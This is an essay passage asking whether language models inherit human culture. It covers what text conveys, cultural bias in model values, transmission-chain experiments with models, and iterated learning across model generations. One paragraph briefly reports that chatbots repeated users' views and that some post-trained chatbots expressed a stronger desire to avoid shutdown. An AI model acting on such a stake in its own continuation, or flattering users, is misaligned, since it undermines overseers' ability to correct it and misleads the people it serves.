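Treating humanity as one parent, which was the most defensible reading of Hanson's argument, would give the model a specific parent but would not solve the other problem. Godfrey-Smith discusses collectives that may reproduce as wholes. A buffalo herd can grow and split in two, and a lichen, a partnership between a fungus and an alga or bacterium, can break off a fragment containing both partners. If humanity reproduced like this, its offspring would be another humanity, such as a self-sufficient settlement on Mars. A language model is not another humanity, even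 if it has learned from all of humanity.

Descent from one model to another fits the definition better. Developers often take an existing model and train it further, which produces a new individual of the same kind from a specific predecessor. Godfrey-Smith calls viruses and chromosomes "scaffolded" reproducers because they depend on outside machinery to reproduce, and models could belong with them because they need engineers and computers. It is less clear whether running a thousand identical copies of a model counts as reproduction or growth. Biologists have the same dispute about plants. All Red Delicious apple trees descend through cuttings from one tree in Iowa, and on some views they are still parts of that tree.

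People can be a language model's cultural ancestors for a particular trait if that trait passed from them to the model. They are not its parents in any biological sense, although there may be parents and offspring among models.

### What text carries

How much of a trait a model can learn from text depends on how much of it people put into words.

Models inherit language itself very well. Brinkmann and colleagues report that models struggle to represent languages for which they have little training text, which suggests that the ability comes from the text and that developers did not build it in. Models also learn how people use language with one another. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), which applies linguistic anthropology to language models, examined conversations with Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The model appeared to have learned conventions of politeness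 and repetition. Sydney also coined new poetic formulas and used them in conversation, so it had learned patterns it could extend as well as sentences it could repeat.

Text leaves out much of speech, including tone, timing and gesture. Newer models also train on recordings, which capture some of this. A larger gap is that many languages have hardly any writing. For some small languages, the longest printed text is a translation of the Bible. A model that learned such a language mainly from this text might use biblical phrasing in everyday conversation.

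For factual knowledge, shared mistakes are better evidence of transmission than shared truths. Scholars use the same principle to work out which medieval manuscripts descend from which. Two scribes who both write the correct word may have worked from unrelated sources, but if they make the same ten unusual mistakes, one probably copied the other or both copied the same manuscript. Brinkmann and colleagues note that many models make implicit assumptions about the sex of nurses and doctors. A machine could have learned the boiling point of water from measurements, but not the assumption that a doctor in a story is a man, which the model learned from human writers.

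*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues for this point more generally. It treats text as the product of concepts in the writers' minds and shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions, a network that learns to predict the next word will come to represent those concepts. On this account, a model learns humanity's compressed picture of the world. That picture includes numbers because they help people reason, and it omits whatever neither human senses nor instruments can detect. A model trained only on human writing would therefore inherit our blind spots along with our discoveries. It would also miss things that writers leave out because every reader knows them.

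People pass on norms partly through which opinions and words they tend to express together. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example that Americans who accept that humans are changing the climate also tend to favour gun regulation, although climate science implies nothing about guns. Jansson thinks language models succeed partly because they capture such associations. He also describes ripped jeans, which can suggest poverty, punk rebellion or an interest in fashion, depending on who wears them and where. A model can learn these meanings from the words that surround mentions of the jeans, without a list of rules.

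However, writing gives a distorted record of how often people obey their norms. Hardly anyone writes about a queue in which everybody waited their turn, but someone may write a column complaining about a person who pushed in. Readers of the column can learn the norm clearly, but they get the impression that violations are common. They also don't experience the disapproval they would face if they pushed in themselves. A model can therefore learn a norm well without being exposed to the social pressure that makes people follow it, though post-training supplies another kind of pressure.

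A language model can describe a value without acting on it. A pretrained model can continue a speech by a saint or a swindler, but the values a released assistant acts on depend heavily on post-training. Pretraining also affects how the assistant behaves. Brinkmann and colleagues report that models trained on human text alone tended to repeat users' stated views. They also report that rewarding answers people liked led some chatbots to express stronger political views and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down, although their developers had intended neither.

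Writing about values also leaves out much of what people must give up to follow them. A man who praises generosity in a letter may give nothing to anyone. His neighbours would know this, and a child in his house could learn meanness by watching him, but a model trained on the letter could learn only the praise. To that extent, models may inherit the values people profess better than the values they live by. This could make a model more generous than the people whose writing it learned from, or only better at talking about generosity.

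Text is worst at conveying skills that people learn with their hands. Potters call clay "leather-hard" when it is firm enough to trim but still damp. A model can use the term correctly and tell a beginner when to start trimming, but much of a potter's knowledge comes from handling clay, which the model has never done.

Researchers dispute how much this matters for understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) discusses a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages that two islanders send each other. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, its imitation fails because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is. The example is less convincing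 than it was, because today's models have read a lot about sticks and bears and could give sensible advice. But Bender and Koller's argument is about the connection between language and the world, and a model could give that advice without knowing what a stick feels like in the hand.

Guilbeault and colleagues also report that when people from different cultures picture a concept, their pictures agree most for things they can touch. This suggests why text leaves so much out. Writers don't need to explain what wet clay feels like when readers can touch it themselves. Pictures and video can fill part of the gap, but Guilbeault and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems combine sight and language differently from people.

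A model can help preserve a skill it doesn't have. If it tells a beginner how other potters centre their clay, the beginner can practise until the advice makes sense. Some human coaches teach this way too. It works because the beginner has hands to practise with, which another language model would lack.

### Who chooses the teachers

Children choose whom to copy, within limits. They don't choose their parents or their first language, but a ten-year-old may imitate her older cousin's slang and ignore her uncle's political views. According to Jansson, people also filter new information through what they have already acquired, so their views become more structured as they grow. A vegetarian, for example, will read a recipe for roast lamb differently from a meat-eater.

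A model in pretraining can't choose whom it learns from. Each passage adjusts its parameters a little, whoever wrote it, though passages it already predicts well change it less. Its developers choose for it by removing some text and repeating other text. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it went through its copy of Wikipedia an average of 3.4 times but used less than half of its much larger collection of ordinary web pages. Each word by Wikipedia's editors therefore had, on average, almost eight times as many chances to influence the model as each word in that collection. In terms of the Price equation, OpenAI had raised the editors' cultural fitness.

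In post-training, developers influence the model's behaviour more directly. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who hands in many solutions, and the people who rate its answers to teachers who select the best. The analogy is good but limited. A student who gives the approved answer in class can still complain about the teacher to her friends, who may agree with her. A model has no such outside support, and post-training changes the same network that produced the answer.

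Developers also write text specifically for their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out the character and values it hopes its model Claude will have, and the company uses this document in training. The constitution says that humans created Claude and that the collective record of human civilisation shaped it deeply, so Claude need not feel like an outsider. It also describes Claude as a new kind of entity, different from humans and from the AIs in stories.

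Both statements are consistent with cultural ancestry, but neither implies that Claude is humanity's child. The constitution is poor evidence about descent, though, because Anthropic wrote it to influence the model as well as to describe it. If Claude says it belongs to human civilisation, it may have learned to say so from this document. Similarly, when parents tell an adopted child that she is one of the family, saying it and acting on it help to make it true. Whether that can happen with a model depends less on what it inherited than on how people decide to treat it.

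### Which humans?

People who write a lot in widely used languages influence a model far more than people who don't. This follows from how developers make models, but the effect is harder to measure. In *Which Humans?* (2023), the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave an early GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70). They concluded that the model's psychology was closest to that of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are unusual by world standards.

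Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey data from 107 countries and territories. All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country or territory would, their answers moved closer to the local ones in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. This supports the distinction between describing a value and acting on it, because the models had learned something about the values of many peoples but by default answered like only a few of them.

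A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang asked GPT the same questions in English and Chinese. Its answers in Chinese emphasized context and relationships with other people more than its answers in English did, as Chinese people's answers tend to do in psychological studies. They found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. A single model may therefore have partly different cultural ancestors in different languages.

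These results are less reliable than they look. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how a survey presents its questions can change which culture a model seems to resemble. They also found that a model that agreed with a culture on some issues did not reliably agree with it on others. If a person answered a survey this erratically, we would wonder whether they had settled opinions. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer models could give different results.

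Even a perfect survey would measure resemblance, not ancestry. Suppose that a model's answers about religion and family are closest to those of Swedes. Swedes wrote only a small part of what large models learn from, so the model probably didn't get these answers mainly from them. More likely, it was influenced by English-speaking writers with fairly secular views, or by raters who preferred cautious and tolerant answers, and Swedes happen to give similar answers in surveys.

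Identifying a model's ancestors would require a record of the training text, its authors, how often the developers used each part, and what the raters rewarded. Companies publish little of this for their best models. The raters may come from countries whose writers had almost no influence on the model's pretraining. They may also be following a company's written instructions, in which case some of their influence comes from the people who wrote the instructions.

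People who never wrote for the public can still influence a model if someone else wrote down what they said. A folk song that a collector transcribed from an illiterate singer may reach a model, and the singer is then the model's cultural ancestor for that song. But the collector also shaped what the model inherits by choosing the song, using standard spelling and perhaps leaving out a rude verse.

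### Tool, fossil or teacher

Many researchers would describe language models without reference to descent. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each of these lets people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows it all. We can rely on the price without supposing that it has a mind, and we don't consider it a descendant of the people whose knowledge it summarises.

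This view explains how a model can contain so much knowledge without requiring proof that it has wishes or experiences. It also directs attention to practical questions, such as who controls the technology and whose work it uses. Its weakness as an objection to cultural descent is that something can be both a tool and a descendant, as a sheepdog is both a shepherd's tool and a descendant of wolves. Guilbeault and colleagues, who include Evans, accept the description of AI as a technology but also call the model "a new actor" that changes the culture it has learned from. Prices also change how people behave, but a model can write to the people it influences and give them explanations.

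In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) describe models as stores of compressed patterns from human expression. They call these patterns "fossils" because the patterns keep traces of meaningful activity after the life around it has gone. The patterns become meaningful again only when people interpret them, and the results can prompt people to create something new.

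The case for this is strongest for a model that nobody is running, which is a file of numbers. It is also plausible that a joke needs someone who finds it funny. A model's condolence letter matters because a widow reads it and knows what it is to lose someone. But models' outputs already have effects without a person interpreting them first. When a computer runs a program that a model wrote, the program works or fails whether or not anybody reads the code. Pourdavood and colleagues could answer that "works" means "does what people wanted", so human purposes still supply the standard.

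Their comparison with DNA also implies that a model is not humanity's descendant. DNA does nothing on its own either, since it needs a living cell to use it, and a child inherits DNA but is not itself DNA. On this view, a model is closer to part of the inheritance, and living people would be needed to receive it. If that is right, a society of models without people would have the inheritance but no one to receive it.

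Brinkmann and colleagues describe chatbots as cultural models, meaning individuals that others learn from. This claim concerns what a language model does after its release, so it can be true whether the model is a descendant, a tool or a fossil. It is also among the best-supported claims, though the evidence comes from the game of Go. The quality of professional players' decisions hardly changed between 1950 and 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players learned from the machine, and soon afterwards human play improved sharply.

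After AlphaGo, Go players copied it and also began to play moves that differed from both its moves and earlier human ones. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo had first learned from a large collection of human games, so influence had passed from people to a machine and back, changing at each step.

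## Chains of people and models: does the message change in the same way?

AlphaGo changed what it learned from people, and Go players then changed what they learned from AlphaGo. Everyone who passes on culture alters it, so a model that alters it can still be a cultural descendant, but the direction of the changes matters. If models change stories and arguments in the same directions as people do, culture that passed through them would stay close to the forms people keep returning to. If they change them in other directions, small differences could accumulate until people no longer recognised the result. Psychologists have a method for measuring such changes, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2023.

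### Retelling a story

A transmission chain, as researchers now call it, is a controlled version of the game of telephone. One person reads a story and writes it down from memory, a second reads that version and does the same, and so on. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method famous in his 1932 book *Remembering*. As English students retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale, it became shorter and more familiar. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing.

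Chains can reveal tendencies too weak to see in one person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in iterated learning, in which adults learned a small artificial language from what the previous learner had produced. The first person in each chain learned a language with unpredictable variation, as if English speakers chose between two plural endings at random. Each learner was only slightly inclined to make the language regular, but over the chain the unpredictable variation disappeared.

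When a message is repeatedly retold or relearned, it tends to move towards certain forms, which researchers call cultural attractors. In Sperber's example, the regular five-pointed star is an attractor because people who see a slightly lopsided star tend to draw a regular one. In terms of the Price equation, an attractor is a value that learners leave unchanged on average (Δz is zero), while they raise lower values and reduce higher ones.

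Attractors matter to the question of cultural descent because they let a culture survive inaccurate copying. If a storyteller forgets how a ghost story ends, the next one may invent a similar ending, because both know what frightens people. A language model with the same attractors as people would make similar repairs, but one with different attractors could start with an exact copy of human culture and still move steadily away from it.

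### Five stories and an early ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to summarise each story and make it shorter, leaving out information if necessary. They then gave it its own summary with the same request, twice in succession. They ran five of these three-step chains for each study and measured how much of each kind of information survived.

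In every study ChatGPT favoured the kinds of content that people had favoured. In a story about a wife who cooks for her husband's boss and also goes out for drinks with friends, it kept about 6 percentage points more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes than of those that didn't. In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept about 12 points more of the bad news than of the good. It also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively, so that a man who took an old woman's bag became a thief rather than a helper. It kept about 32 points more of the social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, than of information such as the weather. In two tales modelled on creation myths, negative, social and biologically strange details, such as a man's beard hairs becoming spiders, had an advantage of about 8 points.

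The difference was largest for threats, at about 52 points. ChatGPT read statements about a running shoe that a friend wanted to buy, and kept the warning about sprained ankles while dropping neutral facts and milder complaints. This result is weaker evidence of a bias than its size suggests, because a sensible adviser would also mention the risk of sprained ankles first.

ChatGPT's results differed from the human results in two ways. People had retained gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT retained gossip better. People early in the chain had also been better at passing on details that broke the stereotype, and only later in the chain did stereotypical details survive better. ChatGPT favored stereotypical details from the first step. A plausible reason is that surprising details are easier to remember, which helps someone retelling a story from memory but not a model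 that has the whole text in its input.

Each study also used only five chains, whereas *From Storytelling to Facebook* used 60 for each version of each story, with 1,080 people in total, to test three kinds of content. ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first summary, so the experiment shows more about how it summarises than about how a message would change along a long chain.

### Fifty steps

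Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains. They ran each of 20 human-written texts through a 50-step chain five times for every combination of six models and three instructions, for a total of 1,800 chains. The instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. Software then scored every version for toxicity (roughly, rudeness), positivity, difficulty and length.

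To locate the attractors, the team fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final = I + s × initial

I is the intercept and s is the slope. If each new chain started from the score where the previous one ended, the score would eventually settle at I ÷ (1 − s), provided s is between −1 and 1. At that value, the formula gives a final score equal to the initial one. The team called this value the attractor's position and defined the attractor's strength as 1 − s.

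Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 on a positivity scale from −1 to 1. The attractor is at 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, with a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends the first chain at 0.1, the second at 0.34 and the third at about 0.44. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then to about 0.56. If s were 0 and the attractor were still at 0.5, every text would be expected to reach 0.5 in one chain.

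Perez and colleagues found an attractor in this sense for every model, instruction and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and toxic texts quickly became almost entirely polite. Attraction was stronger when the instruction was freer, so models that continued a text moved it further towards their own tendencies than models that rephrased it. Both freer instructions also led to more positive texts than rephrasing did.

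However, the formula can indicate a strong attractor where there is none. If a chain scrambled every text at random, the slope would also be near zero, because the end would no longer depend on the start. A less extreme problem arose with two of the Llama models, whose texts gathered around two different levels of positivity. A single line can place the attractor between those levels, where few texts end up.

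The models also differed in how they changed texts. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The change after one step was a poor predictor of the change after fifty. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. The way a culture changed as it passed through models would therefore depend on which models were involved.

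Perez and colleagues ran no human chains for comparison. It is hard to believe that people who passed on an insult fifty times would reliably end in courtesy, but their experiment doesn't test this. A chain of people also differs from most of these chains in that every link is a different person. One model repeating a task is more like someone with no memory who keeps finding her own notes, so her quirks add up instead of cancelling out. (Chains in which each new model is trained on the last one's output raise further problems.)

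### A hundred steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 chains of 100 steps each for every starting text, using a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model read a message from "an AI agent" and had to share the important parts with the next agent.

One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, in which the researchers marked 26 details. On average about nine survived, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps, so a reader would learn what the city planned but not that a councillor expected it to cost more.

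Bartlett's students also shortened their story. The results for certainty look less like those from people. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, which scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4. Earlier research had found that doubt tends to disappear as people repeat claims. Gemini removed doubt from the tentative passages too, but it also added some to the confident ones.

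In another test, the starting text described three views of data privacy and said who might hold them. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived. The later versions took no clear side, but they tended to present the issue as a framework with several components rather than as a disagreement between people.

One result does resemble human behaviour. When four arguments about housing or free speech were passed along in the same text, the strong ones were preserved better than the weak ones, but when each was passed along alone, the difference was small or absent. Research on public opinion has similarly found that strong arguments have an advantage mainly when people also encounter competing arguments. However, the researchers adapted their arguments from the public opinion research and then used a language model to check which were strong, which makes the resemblance less impressive.

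The clearest difference was in emotion. Five versions of a post about a new job each expressed a different emotion, and a language model judged which emotion was dominant at each stage. After the hundredth step, Gemini rewrote the message for a human reader.

| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 steps | Still dominant after rewriting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
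| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most of the disgusted posts became hopeful, and most of the hopeful ones became joyful. Anxiety persisted through a hundred retellings between models, then usually turned into hope when the reader was a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training a model to be helpful makes it encouraging. Among people, by contrast, emotional content usually spreads more easily.

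This result may not contradict Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding that their model favoured bad news, because the two studies measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the tone of the whole text. A model could keep the cancelled flight but drop the anger about it. The experiments also used models from different companies and different years, so we can't tell which of these differences matters. Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one model and, for several tests, only one starting text. Running that text 100 times doesn't show what would happen to a different text.

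### Do the instructions produce the pattern?

A model in these experiments follows its prompt, so the pattern might come from the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises this objection after an audit of 576 studies in which language models simulate social behaviour. Given the studies' instructions, six recent models correctly identified what the experiment was about in 65 per cent of cases. They also classified about half the instructions as pushing the simulated people towards a particular result.

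The team then reran five experiments, including a telephone game by Liu and colleagues in which each agent was told to pass on its message "as accurately as possible". In the new version, 15 GPT-3.5 agents passed on 20 texts, five times each. One set of chains kept the original instruction, a second left it out, and in a third the agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible. The meaning drifted significantly faster without the request for accuracy, so the agents' fidelity had come partly from following that instruction. The second and third sets did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that they behave alike, since the test narrowly missed the usual threshold for a difference (P = 0.079).

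The rerun doesn't refute the experiments described above. It used different texts and measured how far a message had moved from the original, not whether it had moved towards gossip, threats or polite moderation. But the objection still applies to them. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter version. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, which encourages a model to drop a councillor's doubts. Perez and colleagues varied the instruction and found that this changed the strength of the attractors. *The PIMMUR Principles* also criticises their design for having models rephrase a text without any lasting memory in which the message could mix with existing beliefs.

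Recognition is a further problem. Acerbi and Stubbersfield reused stories from published research, and ChatGPT could have read the original papers, including their results.

People follow instructions too, and a student who has to retell a story accurately will behave differently from one who wants to amuse a friend. The remedy is to give people and models the same texts and instructions, in chains of the same length. Acerbi and Stubbersfield came closest to this by reusing material from the human experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that ask only how groups of machines behave, so the objection leaves the findings about models largely intact but weakens the claim that people would do the same.

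Laboratory chains of people are also simpler than cultural transmission in everyday life. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, had speakers with high- or low-prestige regional accents tell a creation story, and found that both the speaker's prestige and the story's content affected how it was transmitted. In the model chains, the text has no speaker's voice attached, and no link in the chain has a better reputation than another.

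### A bias, or the trace of one

Even if better experiments confirm the resemblance, a model might only be reproducing the traces that human biases left in its training text. Acerbi and Stubbersfield explain people's preference for information about threats by evolution, since ignoring a danger usually does more harm than ignoring a benefit. ChatGPT has never been in danger, but they argue that people preserved and spread the texts that suited their biases, and that the model learned from those texts. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* concludes from this that the human biases found in laboratories also operate in the wider culture.

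Research on reasoning raises the same question. People often accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, many will agree that if all flowers need water and roses need water, then roses must be flowers. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports similar effects in models and notes that training on human language alone can produce them. A model may have copied people's faulty inferences, but it may also have learned, as people do, that relying on familiar facts to reach conclusions usually works.

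A tendency counts as a transmission bias whatever causes it. A model that reliably keeps bad news therefore has the bias, and applies it to the story it is given instead of merely reciting old ones. The cause matters more for how long the bias will last, since later training could remove the bias from a model, just as it could remove the advice against eating rotten meat.

Post-training can also bias a model, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield go too far when they write that a model's biases can only come from its training material, unless "material" includes everything developers reward in post-training. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after post-training and found that it strengthened the pull towards low toxicity, weakened the attractors for difficulty, and moved those for difficulty and length. The near-disappearance of disgust in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains also points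 to post-training, since human writing contains plenty of disgust.

A model's attractors thus seem to come partly from a vast number of writers and partly from one company's staff and raters, whose instructions may change from year to year.

### From machines back to people

Brinkmann and colleagues have tested twice whether people keep what they learn from machines. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), they put an algorithm into chains of people who were solving a planning problem. The algorithm did better than people because it lacked some of their biases. The players directly after it copied its solution and improved, but those further down the chain soon lost the gain as they drifted back towards their own attractor.

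The later study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, had a different result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), 1,155 people tried to earn points in a task whose best strategy required small losses early for much larger gains later. People usually avoid such losses. Among 600 participants in groups without machines, only one found the best strategy. Another 15 groups began with some AI agents that had already discovered it by trial and error. In nine of those groups, people were still using the strategy at the end, several generations later.

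In a simple chain, each player learns from whoever came before, good or bad. Each player has exactly one successor and therefore the same cultural fitness, so there is no selection in the Price equation. Only the transmission term is left, and it favours the old habit. In the second study's 2026 groups, there was selection because participants could choose whom to copy. They could see successful solutions from the previous generation, and most chose to copy the best performer.

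A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that anyone who copies the machine's strategy has a 70 per cent chance of learning it properly. In a chain with one person at each step, the strategy has a 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, chance of surviving five steps. If each generation instead has five people, who all copy someone who has mastered the strategy, a generation loses it only if all five fail. The chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, so the strategy has about a 99 per cent chance of surviving five generations. Real groups did worse, perhaps because people who learn from the same example tend to make the same mistakes.

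Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. It must be hard for people to find by themselves, but they must be able to learn it and easily see its advantage. The task in the 2026 study was designed to meet all three. The two studies also differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that the choice of teachers was decisive.

Most culture isn't scored the way a game is. A Go player finds out within hours whether a new move works, but someone who adopts a chatbot's view of marriage may not know for decades whether it was a good one. Where people can't see which version of an idea is better, they may choose by how each one sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either the original sweetener passages or versions that had passed through the whole chain. Readers found the machines' versions more credible, whether the original had been tentative or overconfident,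 and were more willing to share them. If that holds more widely, the machines' moderate tone could spread among people even where it misrepresents the evidence.

### One line or two?

If people learn from machines that learned from people, "parent" and "child" may be the wrong words for humans and machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes both as part of a single process of cultural evolution, in which each can build on the other's discoveries.

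Nettle's test for inheritance requires influence to run in one direction. Dating each version of a trait largely reconciles two-way influence with this test. A player's style in 2015 may have influenced AlphaGo in 2016, which influenced the same player's style in 2017. Each step runs forward in time, and El Mouden and colleagues' definition applies to each. For that style, the player is both an ancestor and a descendant of the machine. But we are now tracing styles of play instead of people, as Nettle did when he traced songs instead of singers.

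Two lineages can take part in the same process and remain separate. English took thousands of words from French and later gave some back, but they are still two languages. The 2026 experiment is consistent with this, since the machines were there only at the start and people then kept the strategy going without them. A person who learns something useful from a machine and no longer needs the machine has gained a cultural ancestor but hasn't merged with it.

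In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg speculate about a much closer union, in which people and AI could come to depend on each other so much that natural selection would act on the combination. Something similar happened with mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but they now reproduce only inside cells, and few human cells can manage without them.

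This would require people and their machines to succeed or fail together, not just exchange ideas, and new combinations of them to inherit their features from old ones. At present, people can switch chatbots in an afternoon, and a company can sell the same model to competing firms and to both sides of a lawsuit. Models also need people to build and power their computers, while most people could still live without models, though perhaps less comfortably each year.

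If such a union formed, it would not support the argument that machines could carry on after us as our children. Mitochondria are not the offspring of the cells they live in, and they die when the cell does. Machines that had merged with humanity to that extent could not outlive it either.

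## Models trained on other models: what lasts when people leave the chain

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that repeated rephrasing can trap a text in a short loop of sentences. The rephrasing doesn't change the model, but if developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote, the new model can pick up the older one's habits and pass them on in everything it writes. People still write much of the text that models learn from. If they stopped, each new model would have only old human text and text written by other models.

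### Where a chain of learners ends up

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes what happens in a chain where each learner learns only from the one before. The first learner hears some sentences and settles on a language that could have produced them. She then speaks that language to the second learner, who does the same, and so on.

Each learner follows Bayes' rule. Before hearing anything, she gives every possible language a probability, called her prior, which represents her inductive bias. She then raises the probability of languages that explain the sentences well and lowers the probability of the others. If h is a language and d is the data she hears:

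P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if learners choose a language at random according to these updated probabilities, the chance that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability. Neither the starting language nor the amount of data each learner hears changes this result, although the amount of data affects how long the chain takes to reach it.

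The main step of the proof is to show that a chain stays at the prior once it gets there. Suppose that in some generation each language h occurs with its prior probability, P(h). The data d then occur with probability P(d), and the next learner chooses h with a probability equal to the sum of P(h | d) × P(d) over all possible data. By Bayes' rule, that is the sum of P(d | h) × P(h). A speaker of h must produce some data, so the values of P(d | h) add up to 1, and the sum is P(h) again. A standard result about such chains shows that a chain will reach the prior from any starting point, provided that every language can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't just cycle among them.

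Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction on people. Each participant learned a mathematical relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and the chains converged on the relationships people tend to expect.

The theorem applies to human learners as well as machines. A long enough line of people would also lose what its founders happened to say and keep what suits human minds. If machines replaced people as learners, the culture would come to suit the machines instead.

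### What the theorem assumes

Real learners differ from those in the theorem in several ways, some of which change the result. For example, Griffiths and Kalish assumed that all the learners were identical. A chain of learners with different priors has no single prior to converge on, so the result depends on which learners take part and how often.

They also considered learners who always choose the most probable language instead of choosing at random. The result then depends on the data as well as the prior. Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and learners start out 60 per cent confident in A. Each learner hears one word, which points to the speaker's real language 90 per cent of the time. This evidence outweighs the prior, so a learner who hears a B word always chooses B. Mistakes are then equally common in both directions, and in the long run A and B each occur half the time, despite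 the learners' initial preference for A.

Now suppose the word points to the right language only 55 per cent of the time. A learner who hears a B word still thinks A is more likely, so every learner from then on chooses A, and B disappears. The same mild preference for A that had no effect on the first chain determines the outcome of this one. If learners instead chose each language with the probability they assigned to it, A would end up being chosen 60 per cent of the time in both chains.

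A language that learners never leave once they have adopted it is a sink. If there are two or more sinks, the starting point matters because it affects which one the chain ends up in. Similarly, a word is permanently lost if no text contains it any more and the next learner can't invent it.

The theorem also assumes that each learner learns only from the previous one. If each learner hears several speakers, the outcome can depend on more than the learners' biases. If learners also observe the things the language describes, the structure of the world affects the language too. A model that could test its statements against measurements, or run the code it wrote, would therefore have a source of correction other than people. This would help preserve knowledge of the boiling point of water, but not the etiquette of a condolence letter, which depends on how people respond to such letters.

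Finally, the theorem assumes that each learner's data replace the previous data. Keeping old data breaks the chain, because a learner can then learn directly from text written many generations earlier.

### Form A and form B

An invented example shows how much the make-up of the training text matters. Suppose people can say something in two ways, A and B. In each generation, as people learn the language, 2 per cent of the uses of A change to B, and 6 per cent of the uses of B change to A. The two changes balance when A makes up 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.02), or 75 per cent, of all uses.

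Suppose models have the opposite bias, so that 6 per cent of A's uses turn into B and 2 per cent of B's turn into A. If a model's training text contains A with a share of x, its own writing contains A with a share of:

0.94x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.02 + 0.92x

The first model learns from people, who use A 75 per cent of the time, and uses it 71 per cent of the time, a difference few readers would notice. But if each later model learns only from the one before, A's share falls towards 25 per cent, closing 8 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation.

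Adding human text to each generation's data changes where the chain settles. If half the text comes from people who still use A 75 per cent of the time, each model learns from text in which A's share is the average of 75 per cent and the previous model's share. A's share then settles at about 68 per cent. Developers could also keep all the old text, human and machine, and have each new model add as much text as people originally wrote.

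| Training text for each new model | A's share after 10 generations | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 47% | 34% | 25% |
| One-tenth human text | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Half human text | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| All earlier text | 64% | 62% | 25%, but still 58% after 100 generations |

Even one-tenth human text keeps A about halfway between the human level and the machine level, because the human text pulls A back towards the human level in every generation, while the models' bias moves it only slightly each time. Keeping all the old text slows the drift so much that it might not matter for thousands of years, although the bias remains. If people and models took turns, each learning only from the other, A would hover around 50 per cent.

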